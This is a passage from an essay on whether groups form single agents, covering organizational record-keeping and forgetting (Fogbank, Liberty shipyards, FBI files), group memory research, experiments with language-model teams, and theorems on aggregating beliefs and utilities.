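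The comparison has limits, because copies and colleagues are useful for different reasons. The system survives the loss of any two clerks because each can do what the others do. But if the clerks know only what is in the log, and all are up to date, their distributed knowledge is no greater than what each of them knows. Ines, Omar and Ruth are worth having on one committee partly because they notice different things, so they need a common log of their decisions but don't need to think alike.

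Replicating a machine through a shared log also preserves whatever aims the machine had, without adding new ones. Five computers that run the same chess program and receive the same log of moves play as one player with one aim. If they instead hold a bank balance, they make up one account, which has no aim. Even if we credit the account with the goal of never being overdrawn, as we might credit a thermostat with wanting a warm room, the log didn't supply that goal, because a single computer holding the balance would have had it too.

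The goal on page one of the minute book is a log entry. Even if all five clerks copied it into their ledgers, they would still approve the £7,000 request simply because it came first, whereas Ines, Omar and Ruth would ask how many halls each grant would keep open.

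## What happens to organizations when records are lost or cannot be searched

The charity's five clerks can lose any two ledgers and carry on because each ledger is a copy of the same log. Few organizations are that careful. Some write down little about how they work, and others keep huge files that nobody can search.

### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began to refurbish a type called the W76 and needed new Fogbank. The last large supply dated from the 1980s. By 2000, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the agency had few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left. The production facilities were also gone, except for a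 small pilot plant.

The agency planned to finish its first refurbished W76 in September 2007 but finished it a year later. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

GAO puts most of the blame on management. The agency knew Fogbank would be hard to make, so it planned to build a new plant early, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make as a fallback. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and GAO notes that the whole program was delayed by almost exactly the same amount. The agency also cut short the work in the pilot plant. It shelved the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Yet the agency had recorded a warning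 against such assumptions in its own review of an earlier warhead program, and GAO criticizes it for not applying that program's lessons.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) said that it never lost the recipe for Fogbank, and that the departure of experienced staff only complicated restarting production from scratch, according to a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The same year, the Los Alamos laboratory, which works for the NNSA, published an article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", as NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* notes.

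According to the Los Alamos article cited in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank came out too pure. The warheads needed an impurity that the old process had left in, so the agency had to change the new process until its product was equally impure. This suggests that any record is limited, because people who write down a procedure leave out whatever they don't realize is important. If the original workers didn't know about the impurity, better notes might not have preserved what made the old Fogbank work, which was in their equipment and ingredients.

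Losing this knowledge made the agency less competent but doesn't seem to have made it less of an agent. It still had its goal, noticed that it was failing, and corrected the process while developing a substitute as a fallback. GAO treats NNSA as the same organization that neglected its records in the 1980s, although NNSA took over the work from other parts of the Department of Energy only in 2000.

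### How fast shipyards forget

Fogbank is a single case, chosen because something went wrong. Economists have tried to measure forgetting more systematically, often by studying the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The yards needed far fewer hours of labor per ship as they gained experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, asked how long the benefit of that experience lasted.

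Nobody can observe a shipyard's knowledge directly, so researchers infer it from production. They assume that the yard's stock of experience in month *t* is

E(t) = λE(t − 1) + q(t)

where q(t) is the number of ships it built that month and λ is the share of the old stock that survives. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing and its experience is simply the total number of ships it has built. Suppose a yard builds ten ships a month for three months and then stops for a month. With λ = 1 its stock is 30 at the end. With λ = 0.75 it reaches about 23 and then falls to about 17.

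To estimate λ, a researcher can calculate the stock for every yard and month using different values of λ, then keep the value that best predicts productivity after allowing for things like the number of workers. If yards that slow down tend to be less productive afterwards than their total output would suggest, the best value will be below 1.

Argote and her colleagues found that knowledge depreciated rapidly. The physicist César Hidalgo, whom kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at 15% to 25% a month and a later one by Peter Thompson at 3% to 6%. The difference is enormous when it compounds over a year without production:

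| Knowledge lost each month | Knowledge left after a year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 6% | 48% |
| 3% | 69% |

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used data built from primary sources in the National Archives and concluded that the rate of forgetting was much lower than earlier studies had reported and "may well be zero".

The method makes such disagreements likely, because it counts anything that lowers productivity after a slowdown as forgetting. A yard that switches to a different kind of ship will probably need more hours at first, even if its workers remember everything about the old kind. Thompson's data made it possible to control for changes in what the yards were building. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes similar doubts about aircraft production. Two economists at McDonnell Douglas, who had seen what happens on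 an assembly line when production slows, asked whether workers really forget or something else disrupts them.

There is some doubt about how much the shipyards learned in the first place. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, linked the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment and to lower quality, which he measured by a ship's chance of developing dangerous fractures. If a yard raises output by welding less carefully, the increase can be mistaken for learning.

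*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* examines seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and finds virtually no depreciation of knowledge. The firm's drawings and project files may explain this result, but the study can't show that they do because it has no similar firm without files for comparison.

To say what records contribute, we would at least need to know how much an organization forgets because people leave. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could separate this from the fading of individual skills, because they had data on individual paramedics. They studied ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Let λ now be the share of past experience that a paramedic who stays retains from one period to the next, and let γ be the share of a departed paramedic's experience that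 remains useful to the company. If new recruits' recent experience is worth as much as everyone else's, the company's forgetting divides into two shares:

- fading skills: (1 − λ)/(1 − γ)
- staff turnover: (λ − γ)/(1 − γ)

For example, if λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.7, fading skills account for a third of the loss and turnover for two-thirds. David and Brachet found the same proportion in their data.

With a perfect record, a company would keep as much of a paramedic's experience after she left as it would have kept had she stayed. In the formula, γ would equal λ, and turnover would cause no extra loss of experience. David and Brachet suggest that failing to record experience may make both kinds of loss worse, since veterans have nothing to refresh their memories with and recruits have nothing to learn from. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the size of the turnover effect how much of it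 better records would have prevented, since much of a paramedic's skill is manual and hard to record.

### Files the FBI could not use

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI had a written warning that didn't reach some of the people who needed it. In July of that year, an agent in Phoenix sent headquarters and the New York office a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who was learning to fly large jets and had aroused his instructors' suspicion. The Minneapolis agents didn't know about the memo, and the managers at headquarters it was addressed to hadn't seen it either.

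The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". Agents wrote up their interviews, but colleagues elsewhere had no effective way to find and use those files. As with the two sets of medical articles that Swanson connected, the information was in writing but nobody had put it together. On Hiller and Randall's account, the FBI probably didn't know how the two cases might be related, but should have known.

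The effect of better search is harder to judge. The Commission didn't think that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. The search also looks easier in hindsight because we know which memo to look for, while an agent in August 2001 would have had to pick it out from many other warnings that came to nothing. And the memo's addressees could have learned of it without searching if they had read their mail or had someone assigned to read it for them.

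The FBI tried to fix its files by hiring a contractor to build a new electronic system, the Virtual Case File, but abandoned the project in 2005 after spending about $170 million. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed poorly defined requirements and weak management, among other things. The bureau didn't have a full replacement, Sentinel, until 2012. Throughout those years it lacked a way for one office to benefit from what another had written, but it still opened cases, arrested people and set priorities. Whatever unity it had as an agent therefore did not depend on being able to search all its files.

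### Knowing who knows what

Members of a group can make up for poor files by knowing whom to ask. If Omar knows that Ruth understands builders' estimates, he doesn't have to understand them himself. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this a transactive memory system, which consists of what each person remembers and what each knows about the others' memories.

Diane Wei Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested the value of training together in 1995 by having students assemble radios from kits. Some learned the task in groups of three and others alone. About a week later, all of them worked in groups of three, and those who had trained alone met their partners for the first time. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. Observers who watched videotapes also saw them divide up what to remember, coordinate more smoothly and trust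 each other's expertise more, and these differences statistically accounted for their better work.

People who train together may also like each other more or communicate better, and later experiments by Moreland and his colleagues tested whether this explained the advantage. When they trained people in groups and then reshuffled the groups, the advantage disappeared, so it can't have come from a general lesson about teamwork. In another version, people trained alone but received written information about their partners' skills, and their groups did about as well as those that had trained together. Written information about whom to rely on, with no instructions for building a radio, could thus replace the shared experience, at least for a radio kit and a single session.

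Such knowledge is useful only if a group can act on it. David and Brachet note that an ambulance company usually has to send whichever crew is nearby and free, so it can't easily match each patient to the best paramedic. Transactive memory is also fragile, much as the weapons agency's knowledge was, because the better a group divides up the remembering, the more it loses when a member leaves.

Groups are surprisingly bad at another kind of remembering, which is recalling a list together. Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth each work alone to list as many of last year's twenty grants as they can remember. Each lists ten, and together their lists cover sixteen different grants. If they had worked together, they would probably have remembered more than ten but fewer than sixteen. Psychologists call this *collaborative inhibition*. Mary Susan Weldon and Krystal Bellinger showed it in 1997 by comparing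 groups of three with the pooled answers of three people who worked alone.

The leading explanation is that people disrupt each other's recall. Ines may go through the year month by month while Omar goes valley by valley, and each interruption makes the other lose their place. Most of these experiments use strangers and material that doesn't matter to them, and the effect isn't universal. Michelle Meade and colleagues found in 2009 that expert pilots recalled flight scenarios better together than apart. A committee of strangers should still write down what they remember before they start talking.

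This result is a problem for anyone who wants to infer from a group's performance that it is a single agent. The three people working alone remember more than three people in conversation, but they have less claim to be one agent, because they don't interact and an experimenter merges their lists afterwards.

### Bad information or weak members

When an organization fails, its people may have reasoned badly, or they may have reasoned well about the wrong information. These causes are hard to tell apart in real organizations because nobody can rerun August 2001 with smarter agents and the same files. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, does something similar with AI language models, varying their capability separately from the rules by which they share information.

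One of Han's puzzles has twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards, each of which rules something out. Small models act as workers. Each copies its cards into records, a program checks the records against the cards, and the valid ones go into a shared table. A final model then reads the table and answers. Han varied how many cards reached the workers:

| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Trials in which the table settles the answer | Correct answers |
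|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each, some repeated | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With all sixteen cards in the shared table, the small models beat a model almost nine times their size by 58 percentage points. The larger model had the same cards and the same number of calls, but no shared table. Psychologists find something similar in people. Han cites a review of 65 studies in which groups spent most of their discussion on facts that everyone already had, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

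A shared record can also spread mistakes, and an archive full of well-formatted errors may be worse than no archive. In another of Han's tests, where some records were faulty, models that reasoned repeatedly over the contaminated pool never got the answer right, while a group that checked each record before admitting it always did. The check has to cover a record's content as well as its format. When Han added one well-formatted record that misreported its card, comparing records with the cards raised accuracy by 50 points over checking the format alone.

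The benefits were smaller in a test that more closely resembled the committee's two contradictory grant limits. In this test, later observations replace earlier ones, and the group keeps a table of what is currently true. Han compared the gain from a reliable table with the gain from one whose updating rule was broken. The difference was 15 points for two models and 30 for a third, and only the last was statistically clear. In a separate trial with stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the reliable table over the broken one because it could work out the current state from the raw records, but DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. So a well-kept summary is less useful to a reader that can work from the raw records, though even that reader can't use a record it never receives.

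Han's results on search are also mixed. On 300 questions that each require facts from several passages, a method that follows links between names beat ordinary keyword search by about 13 points at finding the needed passages. A trained ranking model scored another 7 points higher. But in a smaller test, Han couldn't establish that the extra passages led to better answers. The final model did about 7 points better when it received the same passages as a plain ordered list rather than as a more elaborate table of links. The committee's search tool could likewise bring up the right page in a form that nobody can use during a meeting.

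These are small artificial tests, some with only ten or twenty trials per condition, and the models were a poor substitute for people with something to gain. Han gave them 2,400 chances to earn a private reward by misreporting what they had seen, and they reported honestly every time. Han's evidence about dishonest members therefore comes from simulated agents that follow programmed rules. In those simulations, inspecting reports helped only if the inspector could recognize a false one. Otherwise, no penalty made any difference. An inspector who couldn't tell what Omar really thought of the hall would not catch him misreporting his view to block a grant.

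Han's design separates bad information from weak reasoning much better than the FBI case or Fogbank does. But a high score on its puzzle doesn't show that the workers, the table and the final model form one agent, which the design wasn't meant to test. The final model chooses the answer, and it chooses better because it has better information, as a detective would with a good filing clerk. Records can make a decision maker more competent and let work continue after the people who started it have left. But a single person with a diary gets both benefits too, so they can't be what turns several people into one agent.

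## Whether rational members add up to a rational whole

Several people may become one agent through how they combine their beliefs and goals, rather than through the records they keep. The 2002 judgment theorem covered only yes-or-no judgments, but most people also have degrees of confidence and want some outcomes more than others.

Economists idealize such a person as an *expected utility maximizer*. She assigns a utility to each outcome, a number for how much she wants it, and a probability to each way the world might be. She then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If Ines thinks a new roof has an 80% chance of lasting, and a lasting roof is worth 10 to her and a failed one −5, the roof's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

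This standard is stricter than List's definition of an agent, but economists routinely apply it to households, firms and governments, as Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. It isn't obvious that a group of people who disagree could ever meet it.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved an encouraging result about choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities that everyone accepts. He assumed that:

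1. each member maximizes expected utility;
2. the group does too;
3. whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + b

The third assumption concerns only indifference, so some weights could be zero or even negative. To rule out negative weights, we can also assume that if every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the group does too.

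By the third assumption, the group's value for a lottery can depend only on what the lottery is worth to each member. A coin toss between two lotteries is worth the average of the two to each member and to the group. The group's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' values plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve averages in this way.

The assumptions are more demanding than they look, and someone who cares about equality might reject the third. A group might try to be fair by valuing each outcome at what it is worth to the worst-off member. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ines or Omar 1 and the other 0. Each expects 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome worth 0.5 to each. The group values the toss at 0, because somebody ends up with 0 however the coin lands, but it values the certain outcome at 0.5. It therefore prefers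 the certain outcome even though its members are indifferent, which breaks the third assumption.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism, an interpretation that philosophers and economists still dispute. For group agency, the theorem shows that a group can maximize expected utility without having goals independent of its members' goals. But it doesn't determine how much weight each member's utility gets, so somebody has to choose the weights.

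### Umbrellas and ice cream

The theorem assumes that everyone has the same probabilities. To see what goes wrong without this, suppose Nora sells umbrellas and Sam sells ice cream, and they are thinking of renting a stall together at Saturday's fair. Nora gains 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. Sam's payoffs are the reverse. Nora is fairly sure of rain, and Sam is fairly sure of sun:

| | Value if it rains | Value if it's dry | Probability of rain | Expected value |
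|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | +1 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Sam | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Group with equal weights | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

Both want the stall. But a group that weights their utilities equally gets a utility of 0 from it whether or not it rains, so the group is indifferent to the stall however likely it thinks rain is.

Unequal weights would help here. If the group gives Nora's utility a weight of 0.6 and Sam's 0.4, and puts the probability of rain at 0.6, it expects a small gain from the stall. But if the losses are larger, so that each of them gains 1 in the right weather and loses 8 in the wrong weather, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = +0.1, and both still want the stall. With the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, the group now expects a loss either way, of 2.6 if it rains and 4.4 if it doesn't.

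Nora and Sam would both still want the stall if the losses were anything up to 9. If the group's probability of rain has to lie between theirs, the group will accept every stall they both want only if it has exactly Nora's goals and beliefs or exactly Sam's. Any compromise between the two will turn down some of those stalls.

### The general results

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group respects unanimous beliefs and never picks an option over another that every member expects to be better. They proved that the only procedures for combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group always takes its probabilities from the same member.

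Their theorem concerns a procedure that has to work for many different sets of opinions, but Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found that even a single set of members can cause the problem. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives exact conditions in a simpler setting and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish with an earlier version for two people.

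In the two-person case, both members and the group maximize expected utility, and an outcome's utility doesn't depend on which state of the world produced it. The members have different probabilities, and neither's utility function is just the other's on a different scale, or that scale turned upside down. Then:

- If the group strictly prefers whatever both members strictly prefer, it must have one member's probabilities and the same member's utilities.
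- If the group must also side with a member who has a strict preference when the other is indifferent, no such group is possible.

The second condition excludes even dictators, because a group that copied Nora would be indifferent whenever she was, whatever Sam wanted.

In larger groups, if each member has a preference between some two lotteries that all the others are indifferent between, the group must take its probabilities from one member. If no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the group must take its utilities from one member. If both conditions hold, it must take its probabilities and utilities from the same member.

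The theorems therefore apply only when members disagree about both facts and goals. If Nora and Sam agreed about the weather, Harsanyi's weighted sum would work. If they both sold umbrellas and split the takings, the group could average their probabilities. But members of most committees, including Ines, Omar and Ruth, disagree about both.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Perhaps a group shouldn't always do what its members unanimously want. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) argues for this with the example of a poor country whose people are deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and welcome that. The rest want to keep their traditions, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. They all want the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement doesn't count in favour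 of building it, because their reasons conflict.

Even an agreed probability can mislead a group. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white draws is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn white will say odd, since the other person has probably drawn black. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even, and the observer should reject their shared opinion. If each had written down the colour of their ball instead of their opinion, the observer could have counted the white draws directly.

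Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that the impossibility can be avoided by requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences only between options whose results depend on events to which all members assign the same probability. The group's utilities and probabilities are then weighted averages of those of its members.

But a group that averages probabilities has trouble learning. Dietrich adapts an example in which two men are deciding whether to fight a duel. There are three possibilities:

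| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

They then learn that nobody has a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group should drop the last column and rescale the others. The probability that the first man is stronger is then 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. But if each man first updates his own probabilities, they get 0.94 and 0.50, which average 0.72. So the group's belief depends on whether the men combine their opinions before or after updating.

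Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak argue in *Groupthink* (2014) that groups should follow Bayes' rule for the same reason individuals should. The usual argument is that someone who plans to revise her probabilities any other way will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money.

The *geometric* average avoids the problem. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the duel this gives 0.80 after the news, whichever step comes first. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states, a group can be fully rational essentially only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average. He assumes that the group follows Bayes' rule, that small changes in its members' attitudes don't make its own jump, and that it respects unanimous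 indifference when all its members have the same beliefs.

So a rational group is possible, but it will sometimes overrule everyone in it. Both duellists want to fight because each is confident of winning, but the group at first refuses. Refusing seems right for an adviser judging on the two men's behalf, but it is less attractive to people deciding whether to join a group. Nora and Sam, for example, both expect to do better from the stall than from a partnership that turns it down.

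### Settling a bet

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, starts from what two people would agree to when building a machine to act for both of them. They have different goals, and their beliefs differ even though each knows what the other believes. A policy for the machine is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy looks better to both people, each judging by their own goals and beliefs.

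In the example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

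A robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can't match this. If neither person has more than twice the other's weight, it can always split the cake, and if one does, that person gets all of it whatever the colour. To do better for both, the robot has to change the weights when it sees the tint. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the machine always picks the action with the highest value of

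w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

Here P_A is the probability Alice assigned beforehand to everything the machine has observed so far, given its past actions, and E_A is the utility she would now expect from the action. P_B and E_B are the same for Bob. With equal starting weights, one red tint shifts the balance to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Three separate observations of that kind would make it 729 to 1. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

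The machine therefore needs a history of its observations, or at least a running score of how well each person predicted them. In earlier examples, records affected what a group believed, but here they also affect which goals the whole pursues. Two machines with the same builders and the same starting weights will serve different people if one has seen red and the other green. If the machine lost both its history and its scores, it could no longer determine whose goals to favour, even if Alice and Bob hadn't changed their minds about anything.

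This seems to contradict the impossibility theorems, since the machine respects both people's wishes and still maximizes a kind of expected utility. It avoids them by mixing beliefs with goals. Critch shows that it behaves as if a hidden coin had decided both how the world works and whose goals are the right ones, so that evidence about the world is also evidence about what to want. Mongin describes a related solution, in which an outcome's value may depend on the state of the world and the group adds up its members' expected utilities. For Nora and Sam, this means weighting Nora's gains and losses by 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't, and Sam's the reverse. The stall is then worth 0.8 whether or not it rains. But Mongin objects that we can then no longer separate the group's beliefs from its goals. List's definition of an agent requires both, so it is doubtful whether such a whole meets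 it.

The arrangement also has practical limits. Once the robot has seen red, Bob expects no cake and would much rather split it. A machine can hold him to the deal, but without one, either person might back out, as José did when he went home on the way to the bank. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, since "always serve Alice" is Pareto optimal too. It assumes that Alice and Bob have already taken account of each other's views. If Bob disagrees because he has seen the camera and Alice hasn't, she would do better to ask him about it than to bet against him.

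### A committee with vetoes

So far the groups have always been able to rank their options. John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, once argued that a group can do without a complete ranking and still be perfectly sensible. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain that argument and then reject it. Their example is two friends choosing a pizza, who value the toppings as follows:

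| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and accept an offer to swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The pizza they end up with depends on the order of the offers. If anchovy is offered first and pepperoni second, they take the anchovy, and David vetoes the pepperoni. If pepperoni is offered first, they take it, and John vetoes the anchovy.

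No utility function describes the pair. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function would have to give both the same utility. The same goes for anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then also have the same utility, but both friends prefer pepperoni.

Still, nobody can exploit them by leading them through a circle of swaps, since every swap they accept makes both better off. Wentworth concluded that any system that has gaps in its preferences but can't be exploited this way can be viewed as a committee whose members all have vetoes. A financial market is one example. Its traders won't simply give each other their wealth, so how the market responds to an offer depends on who has grown rich so far. But fitting this description doesn't show that a system contains several agents, since one person who likes both pizzas and keeps whichever she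 already has fits it too.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of such a committee have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. John could promise not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that over many evenings the deal turns 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so in effect 20 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. David gains 2 from each swap to anchovy and loses 1 from each swap to pepperoni, so he is 20 better off, and so is John. If offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy, David would lose. They can correct for this by drawing lots when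 they sign the deal to decide which promises take effect, setting the odds so that they expect as many anchovy pizzas as before.

The general claim is that whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, some deal of this kind gives its members a better distribution of outcomes. The group therefore has reason to keep making such deals until a utility function describes its preferences. If this is right, a committee with vetoes would eventually become a single utility maximizer.

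That is a large conclusion to draw from an argument that Wentworth and Lorell themselves call a sketch. For it to hold, the members must be able to make binding agreements and keep bargaining from breaking down. They must also share beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no odds that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this last problem, which returns us to the case of Alice and Bob. The group also has to remember its deal, because if John and David forget who won the draw, each will go back to vetoing whatever he dislikes.

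### When everyone gains from joining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when every member of a group is better off as part of it. They define an agent as a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes, with high probabilities for the outcomes it favours. An outcome's utility to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns it. They have language models in mind, but their mathematics applies to any agent that fits this definition.

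Averaging the members' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities gives a *logarithmic pool*, which is the weighted geometric average again. If member i has weight βᵢ, and Z is whatever number makes the total come to 1, the group's probability for outcome o is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

A member gains by joining if her average utility is higher when outcomes follow the group's probabilities than when they follow her own.

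Imagine that Ines and Omar both strongly favour repairing a hall's roof, but disagree about whether its boiler or its windows should come second. With equal weights:

| | Roof | Boiler | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Omar | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Linear pool (plain average) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With natural logarithms, Ines's average utility is −0.358 on her own and −0.318 in the logarithmic pool, a gain of 0.04. Omar gains the same amount. The logarithmic pool gives little probability to any option either of them strongly dislikes, and most of the probability it takes away goes to the roof. In the linear pool, each person's average utility falls to −0.445, because windows become five times as likely as Ines would make them and boilers five times as likely as Omar would.

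A linear pool can't make every member better off. It works like drawing lots for whose list to follow. When outcomes follow Omar's list, no list gets a higher average score than his own, so Ines scores at most what he does. The same holds whoever's list is drawn, so her average score in the pool can't exceed the average of what the members score alone. This limit also applies to the member who scores highest alone. That member's own score is already at least the average, so they can't gain from the pool, and they lose if the lists differ.

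With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool of two members fails as well. If the choice is between the roof and the boiler, and Ines gives the roof 0.9 and Omar gives it 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79. Both favour the roof, so Omar gains because the pool gives it more than he does, and Ines loses because the pool gives it less than she does. In general, the pool's probability lies between those of the two members. The member with the lower probability for the roof therefore gains only if that probability is above one half, and the other member gains only if theirs is below one half. They can't both gain, because the lower probability can't be above one half while the higher one is below it.

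Lee and colleagues prove that when there are three or more outcomes, groups of any size can have every member gain, although for some sets of members no weights make this possible. They also show that a member's gain equals her own uncertainty minus the group's, minus a measure of how far the group's list departs from hers. So for everyone to gain, the group must be less uncertain than each of its members.

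That makes the gain look less like a benefit of cooperation. If Ines chose the roof every time, her average utility would be −0.105, much better than in either pool. She gains from joining Omar only because the definition holds her to her own list when she acts alone. The definition also treats what an agent expects as what it wants, which is odd for people, since a farmer can expect a drought without wanting one.

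The results on splitting an agent into subagents are more useful for the question of parts and wholes. Any agent that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of two or more different subagents, for any number we choose. We can even choose some of the subagents in advance and find others that complete the pool. So being able to describe something as a group of agents in this way is no evidence that it is one.

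It also makes no difference to the group whether it counts Ines as one member or as several subagents who share her weight and pool to her list, though it can matter a great deal to the subagents. We could split Ines into two equally weighted parts, with probabilities of roughly 0.908, 0.091 and 0.001 for one and 0.826, 0.083 and 0.092 for the other. Ines as a whole still gains 0.04 from working with Omar, but her first part, which strongly opposes spending money on windows, loses about 0.07. If Rovane is right that Ruth's concern for her valley belongs to a smaller agent within her, that agent could likewise be worse off in a committee that Ruth is glad she joined.

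## Tests of whether a group behaves as one agent

We can describe almost any agent as a group of subagents, and we can often describe several agents as one. Neither description is very informative unless it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as one economists have about shopping.

### Couples at the shops

Suppose coffee gets slightly dearer, and we give a shopper just enough extra money to leave her as well off as before. She may then buy more tea. If tea gets dearer by the same small amount instead, and we compensate her again, her purchases of coffee should rise by exactly as much. To see why, let *e* be the least she has to spend to reach a given level of satisfaction. The amount of tea she buys is the rate at which *e* rises with the price of tea, and the same goes for coffee. Each effect is therefore the same second derivative of *e*:

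∂tea/∂p(coffee) = ∂²e/∂p(tea)∂p(coffee) = ∂coffee/∂p(tea)

Economists put these effects for every pair of goods into a table called the Slutsky matrix. If one person with stable goals is choosing, the table is symmetric.

A household with one set of goals should also pool its income, meaning that its purchases depend on how much money it has and not on who earned it. Suppose Marta and José live together, and her pay rises by £100 a week while his falls by £100. If they shop as one decision-maker, they should keep buying the same things.

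Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out how a couple would behave if the partners had different goals. They assume only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other affordable choice would be better for one partner without being worse for the other. Such a couple acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, like Harsanyi's group. If the weights were fixed, the couple would pass both tests above. But the weights may change with prices and incomes, which can give one partner more say.

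This adds a second effect to every price change. Whatever shifts the balance of power towards Marta, the couple's purchases move in the same direction, towards what she wants. So the effect of price *j* on purchases of good *i* is

symmetric part + uᵢ × vⱼ

where vⱼ is how far the price shifts the balance of power, and uᵢ is how far such a shift changes purchases of good *i*. This is a strong restriction when there are many goods, since one list of u's and one list of v's must account for all the asymmetry in the table. With fewer than five kinds of goods, any pattern of asymmetry fits.

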